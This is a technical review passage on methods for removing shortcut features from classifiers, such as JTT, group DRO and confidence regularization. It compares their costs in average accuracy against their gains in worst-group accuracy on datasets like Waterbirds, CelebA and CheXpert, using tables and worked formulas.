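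Neither group DRO nor DFR is consistently better. Group DRO did better on five of the nine datasets and DFR on four. In the results that Li and colleagues collect, DFR leads on Waterbirds and, narrowly, on CivilComments, while group DRO leads on CelebA and MultiNLI.

The quality of the group labels can also change the ranking. With imperfect labels from SpRAy, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, below the uncorrected network, while P-ClArC rose from 76.6% to 78.3%. Delzer and Bender attribute such erratic changes mainly to validation sets with two images per minority group. A model that gets half of each minority group right has a one in 16 chance of classifying all four validation images correctly. Among 50 such models, about three would look perfect on both groups by luck.

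Delzer and Bender did not test LfF, JTT or ECS+GA, so the evidence for ranking these methods comes largely from the teams that proposed them. Some of that evidence is also the same experiment reported twice. For example, Li and colleagues' figures for standard training on Waterbirds and CelebA match those of Liu and colleagues to the decimal, so they are not a replication.

The most common ranking is group DRO with true labels first, then JTT, then standard training. It holds for worst-group accuracy on the four datasets of Liu and colleagues and on CheXpert. Comparisons among the methods that detect minority samples are less consistent. In the best-epoch results of Zhao and colleagues, LfF beats plain reweighting with ECS at every bias ratio on the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 but loses to it at every ratio on the second, which differs only in the kinds of corruption.

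## The cost in accuracy of removing a shortcut

Most comparisons of debiasing methods rank them by unbiased or worst-group accuracy. On test data with the same shortcut as the training data, debiased models are usually less accurate than models trained the standard way. Whether removing a shortcut improves accuracy in use depends on how often the shortcut still works on the data the model is given there.

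### The effect depends on the test data

Suppose there are two classes, and a shortcut rule gets every aligned sample right and every conflicting sample wrong. The intended rule gets 85% of each kind right. If a share $\pi$ of the test samples is aligned, the shortcut rule's accuracy is $\pi$, so switching to the intended rule changes accuracy by $0.85 - \pi$.

| Aligned share of test data | Shortcut rule | Intended rule | Effect of removing the shortcut |
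|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 85% | −10 points |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | none |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | +35 points |

The bias ratio of the training data does not appear in this calculation. It matters only if the test data has the same ratio, the assumption behind average accuracy.

Published results on Waterbirds disagree on whether debiasing lowers or raises average accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that JTT, which retrains on repeated copies of the samples that a briefly trained model got wrong, lowered it from 97.3% to 93.3%. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* that their method, SCER, raised it from 84.1% to 92.1%. The two averages probably weight the groups differently. Liu and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, but in the test images half of the birds of each kind have the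 wrong background. With the test proportions, their baseline model's accuracy would average about 86%, close to the 84.1% baseline for SCER.

### Measured costs

The next table shows how four methods changed accuracy relative to standard training in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The change in average accuracy comes before the slash and the change in worst-group accuracy after it, both in percentage points.

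| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments-WILDS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | −1.3 / +3.3 | −13.1 / +17.2 | −0.4 / +0.1 | −0.1 / +3.1 | −3.7 / +5.9 |
| LfF | −6.1 / +5.4 | −10.5 / +30.0 | −1.6 / +2.3 | −0.1 / +1.4 | −4.6 / +9.8 |
| JTT | −4.0 / +14.1 | −7.6 / +33.9 | −3.8 / +4.7 | −1.5 / +11.9 | −4.2 / +16.2 |
| Group DRO | −3.8 / +18.8 | −2.7 / +41.7 | −1.0 / +9.8 | −3.7 / +12.5 | −2.8 / +20.7 |

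JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Group DRO, which uses true group labels, improved worst-group accuracy more and lost less average accuracy, so giving up the shortcut can't account for all of JTT's loss. The difference is clearest on CelebA, where JTT lost almost three times as much average accuracy as group DRO.

On CelebA, standard training had 95.6% average accuracy and 47.2% worst-group accuracy, while JTT had 88.0% and 81.1%. The worst group under standard training is blond men, who make up 0.9% of the training data. In a thousand photographs like those in the training set, JTT would make about 76 more mistakes in total but about three fewer on blond men. By these figures, JTT would be more accurate overall only if blond men made up at least about a fifth of the photographs.

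A December 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues repeats these four figures from 2021, so it can't show whether the loss of accuracy has since shrunk. Its new results are for their own method, NSF, which lost 3.8 points of average accuracy over the four datasets and gained 20.8 points on the worst group. NSF gained more on the worst group than JTT did, for a similar loss of average accuracy.

SCER trains with group labels, and Park and colleagues report lower costs for it on several datasets:

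| Dataset | Standard training: average / worst group | SCER: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 95.1% / 62.6% | 92.7% / 91.4% |
| MetaShift | 91.3% / 82.6% | 91.6% / 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | 80.9% / 66.8% | 80.4% / 76.8% |
| CivilComments | 85.4% / 63.7% | 81.7% / 74.0% |

The CelebA baseline comes from a 2023 benchmark, and its worst-group accuracy is 15 points higher than that of Liu and colleagues' baseline. The 2.4-point loss in accuracy on CelebA is much smaller than JTT's, but about the same as the loss in 2021 from group DRO, which trains with group labels. Most of the apparent progress since JTT may therefore come from the group labels.

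The largest drop in average accuracy in these papers is on CheXpert, the collection of chest X-rays. Li and colleagues report average accuracies of 89.8% for standard training, 81.9% for NSF, 78.9% for group DRO and 75.2% for JTT. But the three methods raised accuracy on the worst group by 29 to 43 points.

Debiasing can also lower average accuracy by more than it raises worst-group accuracy. When Li and colleagues swapped the target and the bias attribute on CelebA, NSF raised worst-group accuracy by less than two points but lowered average accuracy from 98.6% to 95.8%, tripling the overall error rate.

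### When high accuracy overstates skill

Some of the accuracy that debiasing removes came from the shortcut, so it didn't show that the model could do the task. On the second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, at a bias ratio of 99%, Zhao and colleagues found that a network with standard training classified 99.6% of the aligned test images correctly, compared with 79.5% for a network trained on unbiased data.

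The first network can get aligned images right by identifying the corruption, whereas the second has to recognise the object. The first network's 99.6% accuracy on aligned images therefore measures how well it recognises corruptions. Judging from its unbiased accuracy of 20.6%, it gets only about 12% of images right when the object and corruption don't match.

If a debiasing method worked perfectly here, accuracy on aligned images should fall by about 20 points. A debiased network that still scored 95% on them would probably still be using the corruption. A drop on aligned images is therefore partly a sign of success, and the unbiased network is a better reference point than standard training. But anyone whose future images have the same correlation does lose accuracy. With these figures, the shortcut-dependent network is more accurate when more than about 77% of the images are aligned.

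### Giving up a cue that predicts the label

A classifier can always ignore information that it doesn't need. On a given distribution, the best classifier that can use the shortcut is therefore at least as accurate as the best one that cannot. How much the shortcut adds depends on how uncertain the other evidence is. If the two classes are equally common and the shortcut is independent of the other evidence within each class, the log-odds simply add:

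$$\log\frac{p(y=1 \mid x, a)}{p(y=-1 \mid x, a)} = \log\frac{p(y=1 \mid x)}{p(y=-1 \mid x)} + a\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Here $x$ stands for the intended features, and $a = \pm 1$ is the class that the shortcut indicates. At a ratio of 95%, the last term is ±2.9. The most accurate classifier then predicts $a$ unless the intended features favour the other class by more than 19 to 1.

Real classifiers can also rely partly on a shortcut. Suppose the intended features give a normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that makes it right 85% of the time. The classifier then adds $u$ to the score of the class the shortcut indicates.

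| Weight $u$ on the shortcut | Aligned | Conflicting | Average at 95% aligned | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 (best average) | 99.3% | 35.1% | 96.1% | 67.2% |
| 1.0 | 97.9% | 51.5% | 95.6% | 74.7% |
| 0.5 | 93.8% | 70.4% | 92.6% | 82.1% |
| 0 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Reducing the weight from 1.42 to 1.0 lowers average accuracy by half a point and raises accuracy on conflicting samples by 16 points. Going from 0.5 to 0 lowers average accuracy by 7.6 points and raises accuracy on conflicting samples by fewer than 15. In this model, most of the loss in average accuracy comes from removing the last of the shortcut's influence, so a method that only weakens the shortcut can seem to lose almost no average accuracy.

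Park and colleagues prove a result of the same form for their model of the data. In the usual case, the error on the worst group is $\Phi\left(\frac{S - C}{2}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $S$ measures how strongly the classifier relies on the shortcut, and $C$ measures how strongly it relies on the intended features. SCER estimates $S$ and $C$ from each group's average features, and penalises $S$ and rewards $C$ during training. For the groups that the shortcut helps, $S$ has the opposite sign, so lowering it raises their error. Raising $C$ helps both kinds of group, so improving the intended features reduces the accuracy lost by debiasing. If the intended rule in the first example were right 95% of the time, removing the shortcut would not reduce accuracy.

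### Losing a feature that looks redundant

Removing a cue can lower accuracy even if the remaining features fully determine the label. Khani and Liang (2021) proved this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for noiseless linear regression with fewer training examples than features. The target is $y = \theta^{*\top}z$, where $z$ is the vector of core features. The spurious feature is $s = \beta^{*\top}z$, so it adds no information to $z$.

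Many models fit such training data exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest weights. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions in which the training examples vary. On a new input, the errors are

$$\text{without } s: \;\; \theta^{*\top}(I - \Pi)z, \qquad \text{with } s: \;\; (\theta^* - w\beta^*)^\top(I-\Pi)z,$$

where $w = \dfrac{\theta^{*\top}\Pi\beta^*}{1 + \beta^{*\top}\Pi\beta^*}$ is the weight on $s$. The spurious feature thus affects predictions only in directions that the training data does not cover, where it acts as a guess.

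Suppose $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and only $z_1$ varies in the training data. Without $s$, the model learns $2z_1$ and ignores the other two features. With $s$, it learns $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. The coefficient on $z_2$ is now correct, but the error in the coefficient on $z_3$ doubles from 2 to 4. Removing $s$ therefore raises the error for test groups that differ in $z_2$ and lowers it for groups that differ in $z_3$.

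Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even in balanced data, where every target occurs equally often with every value of the feature. They also show that removal can make a model more sensitive to other spurious features. In experiments on CelebA and toxic comments, they found similar effects in non-linear models. Their theorem is about deleting a feature, whereas reweighting leaves the feature in the input, so the theorem applies most directly to methods that erase the shortcut from a network's representation.

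### Concentrating the weight on few samples

Giving a few samples most of the weight makes a model depend on the accidents of those samples. Survey statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average with the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If aligned and conflicting samples each get half of the total weight, the effective sample size is $4\rho(1-\rho)N$ for $N$ samples with bias ratio $\rho$. For the 60,000 images of Colored MNIST, this is about 4,700 at a bias ratio of 98% and about 1,200 at 99.5%. JTT repeats roughly 257 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images 100 times, which leaves an effective sample size of about 360. The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide for a network. A pretrained network may need few images, and a large one may fit all of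 them whatever their weights.

Fazla and Hashemi trained networks on all of Waterbirds or on a tenth of it, always balancing the two classes. Their experiments help separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its mix.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 98.0% | 81.2% |
| All images, groups balanced | 98.2% | 90.0% |
| Random tenth | 96.7% | 62.2% |
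| Random tenth, groups balanced | 93.7% | 92.7% |

Balancing the groups in the full dataset raised accuracy on the worst group by almost nine points without lowering average accuracy. Training on a random tenth of the images lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points, so the loss of data alone did little harm. Training on a balanced tenth lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points compared with balancing the groups in the full dataset. One explanation is that the balanced tenth contains few landbirds on land, the most common group. Another is that the network trained on it relied less on the background, and that removing the last of this reliance lowers accuracy the most.

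The effect of having too few conflicting samples is clearer in SCER's results. On a two-class version of Colored MNIST, SCER's average accuracy was 74.1% at a bias ratio of 80% and 73.5% at 95%, but only 61.0% at 99%. Group DRO's accuracy fell from 73.5% at a bias ratio of 80% to 50.3% at 99%. Both methods had the true group labels, so errors in detecting conflicting samples can't explain these drops.

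### Giving hard and mislabelled samples more weight

Detectors that look for errors also select samples that are hard or have the wrong label. Suppose a network can't distinguish between a set of similar inputs, a share $\varepsilon$ of which have the wrong label. If a detector flags all of the wrong ones and gives them weight $\lambda$, the wrong label wins the weighted vote when

$$\lambda > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

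If 2% of labels are wrong, giving those samples a weight above 49 makes them outweigh the correctly labelled ones. JTT used weights of 50 on CelebA and 100 on Waterbirds, both above this limit. A large network may escape the limit by memorising the wrong labels individually, but the margin for error is small.

Training on unbiased data shows the damage from debiasing directly, because there is no shortcut to give up. Zhao and colleagues trained three models on Colored MNIST with a ratio of 10%, at which colour does not help predict the digit. Standard training scored 97.8%, ECS+GA 96.8% and LfF 95.1%. ECS+GA therefore made almost one and a half times as many mistakes as standard training, and LfF more than twice as many. Zhao and colleagues blame the hard samples that ECS flags when there is no shortcut.

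Removing a shortcut may reduce accuracy more when the data is moderately biased than when it is unbiased. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested LfF with 80% aligned images, it scored 25 points below standard training. The two experiments used different setups, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a test on perfectly unbiased data is probably not the hardest safety check.

Fazla and Hashemi tested EL2N, a score that measures the size of a network's prediction error, by keeping the 10% of training images with the highest scores. They compared this selection with a random 10% and with a selection made by their own method, TCSL-CS. The table gives average accuracy before the slash and worst-group accuracy after it. UrbanCars-B is a dataset of car images in which the background is a shortcut.

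| Selection | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.7% / 62.2% | 81.8% / 66.0% | 76.1% / 51.1% |
| Highest EL2N score | 89.5% / 88.1% | 59.6% / 35.2% | 56.6% / 28.5% |
| TCSL-CS | 92.8% / 91.9% | 85.0% / 79.4% | 86.9% / 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, high error is a good sign that an image is a minority sample, and training on the worst-predicted images greatly improves worst-group accuracy. Applying the same rule to the other two datasets lowers both measures by about 20 points or more. Most of the images selected there were probably hard to predict for reasons other than being minority samples.

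TCSL-CS uses two difficulty scores instead of one. It first trains a network that gives more weight to the samples it already predicts well, so that it learns mainly the shortcut. It then adds the logarithm of this network's probabilities to the outputs of a second network during training, which pushes the second network towards the intended features. Each network's average loss on an image over training measures the difficulty of one kind of feature. The method picks images that are hard for the first network, then fills the remaining places with images chosen by their difficulty for the second. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was still five points lower than with class-balanced training on all of the images, so separating the two kinds of difficulty reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

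### Moving the decision threshold

Reweighting also changes how readily a model predicts each class. If training multiplies the loss on class $y$ by $w_y$, the best possible probabilities change from $p(y \mid x)$ to

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{w_y\, p(y \mid x)}{\sum_k w_k\, p(k \mid x)}.$$

The model then predicts the favoured class on weaker evidence. This lowers average accuracy even if its features are just as good as before.

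JTT's drop in accuracy on CelebA fits this explanation. Its error set consists mostly of blond faces, and repeating the set 50 times raises their share from 15% of the original data to about 72% of the final model's training data. If the extra weight applied evenly to all blond faces, the model would classify hair as blond whenever the true probability of blond hair exceeded about 6.5%. But JTT concentrates the weight on the blond faces that its first model misclassified, so the actual shift in the threshold is less uniform.

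### Rescaling class scores

The formula for the shifted probabilities suggests a correction that takes little compute. After training, one can divide each class probability by $w_y$ and rescale the results to add up to one. The same operation can move a standard network's threshold in the direction that helps its worst group, without retraining.

We can estimate the effect of moving the classification threshold from the published group accuracies if we assume that a network's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group. With standard training on CelebA, the average blond man's score is then 0.07 standard deviations on the wrong side of the threshold, and the average non-blond woman's is 1.66 on the right side. Moving the threshold by 0.86 standard deviations would give both groups an accuracy of about 79%.

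| | Standard training: average / worst group | Threshold moved (estimate) | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 88% / 79% | 88.0% / 81.1% |
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 97% / 73% | 93.3% / 86.7% |

On CelebA, moving the threshold would achieve nearly the same two accuracies as JTT, which suggests that JTT may have done little there beyond making the model more likely to predict "blond". Moving the threshold cannot do the same on Waterbirds, because each class has one weak group. A threshold that favours waterbirds on land causes more errors on landbirds on water. JTT must therefore have changed how the network uses the background.

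Rescaling is an obvious baseline for datasets where the weak groups all belong to one class. Choosing the threshold for the worst group requires labelled validation data, as tuning JTT does. Rescaling reduces one kind of error by increasing another, so using it to restore JTT's average accuracy on CelebA would probably lose much of JTT's gain on blond men.

### Confidence regularization

Methods that reduce the weight of aligned samples also discard useful information about the task. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) introduced *confidence regularization* for language tasks to try to avoid this. Every sample keeps its full weight, but the model is trained to be less certain about samples that a biased model classifies correctly with high confidence.

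The method uses a standard model as a teacher. Let $t_k$ be the teacher's probability for label $k$, and let $b$ be the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. The new model learns to reproduce the softened probabilities

$$\hat{t}_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b}}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives three labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the first label is correct. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, the target for that label is still 0.97. If the biased model gives it 0.95, the target drops to 0.39, with about 0.31 for each of the others. The correct label remains the most likely one because raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order. Weighting samples by $1-b$ instead would reduce the influence of the sample with the 0.95 probability to 5%.

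Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych report a gain of about 7 points on HANS, the test set for the word-overlap shortcut, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary test data. Product of experts gained about as much on HANS but lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by one to four points.

The result shows that some of the usual loss in accuracy is avoidable, but the method has limits that follow from its formula. On aligned samples, the targets still favour the label that the shortcut indicates, so training still encourages the model to use the shortcut, though with less confidence. The new model also learns the teacher's mistakes, because when the teacher misclassifies a conflicting sample, the softened target favours the same wrong label. This matters less when the teacher has memorised the training data, as large networks often do.

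### Keeping the shortcut for some predictions

An ensemble can combine a standard model with a debiased one. In the model with normally distributed scores, averaging a classifier whose shortcut weight is 1.42 with one whose weight is 0 gives a weight of 0.71. Accuracy is then about 94% on average and 63% on conflicting samples. A single classifier with that weight would do equally well. An ensemble does better only if its members make different mistakes on the intended features. Shah and colleagues found that combining several standard networks did not help, presumably because they all relied on the same simple feature.

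Product of experts offers a more natural way to switch between the two uses. People normally discard the biased model after training, but keeping it for data with the same correlation as the training set should recover some of the lost accuracy. The main model alone can handle data without that correlation. This approach still requires knowing which kind of data the system is receiving.

A more selective approach uses the shortcut only when the intended evidence is unclear. Suppose the intended rule is certain and right on 70% of the samples and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is again 85%. The combined rule uses the shortcut instead of guessing.

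| Rule | Average at 95% aligned | Unbiased | Conflicting samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Intended only | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Shortcut only when the intended evidence is unclear | 98.5% | 85% | 70% |

The combined rule's average accuracy is 13.5 points higher than that of the intended rule alone. It is no less accurate on balanced data, because the shortcut is no worse than a guess there, but it is 15 points less accurate on conflicting samples. If the correlation reversed and only 5% of the samples were aligned, the combined rule's accuracy would drop to 71.5%.

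The example assumes that the model is confident only when its evidence is clear, but networks trained on biased data can be confident for the wrong reason. Clark and colleagues trained a model to adjust how much it relies on the shortcut for each example. This helped in a synthetic test but did worse than the plain product of experts on HANS.

Khani and Liang propose *robust self-training*, which removes the spurious feature but tries to preserve the predictions that the feature made possible. One model uses the feature to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a second model learns from those labels without the feature. In the regression example, the second model can learn $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$ directly from $z$. It keeps the benefit for $z_2$, and its answer no longer changes if only $s$ changes, but it also keeps the mistake about $z_3$.

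### Whether to keep a stable shortcut

A shortcut is worth keeping if the correlation is likely to last and all errors are about equally serious. Waterbirds live near water, so a biologist who sorts pictures from the same cameras every year has little reason to ignore the background. Debiasing could add several mistakes for every one it prevents, as it does on CelebA. It may also make the model rely more on another shortcut that nobody has checked.

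The case for keeping the shortcut weakens quickly if the correlation may disappear. In the first example, suppose future data will be 95% aligned with probability $1-q$ and balanced with probability $q$. The shortcut rule's expected accuracy is then $0.95 - 0.45q$, which falls below 85% once $q$ exceeds about 22%.

Unequal costs can justify removal even if the correlation is certain to last. If a mistake on a conflicting sample does $c$ times as much harm as one on an aligned sample, then at 95% aligned the intended rule does less harm when

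$$0.15\,(0.95 + 0.05c) < 0.05c,$$

which means that $c$ is greater than about 3.4. This calculation treats harm as something to add up. Someone who objects to a system that fails the same people again and again may reject it however good the total is. Standard training on CelebA misclassifies more than half of all blond men, and an average of 95.6% doesn't make the system any more useful to them.

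Medical images give another reason to remove a shortcut. Li and colleagues' heatmaps for CheXpert highlighted medical devices for the standard network and clinically relevant areas for the debiased one. If doctors place a device because they already know that a patient is ill, the device predicts illness reliably in hospital records but does not help with patients who have not yet been diagnosed. An average over those records then measures performance on a different population from the one that needs the classifier, even if the correlation in the records is stable.
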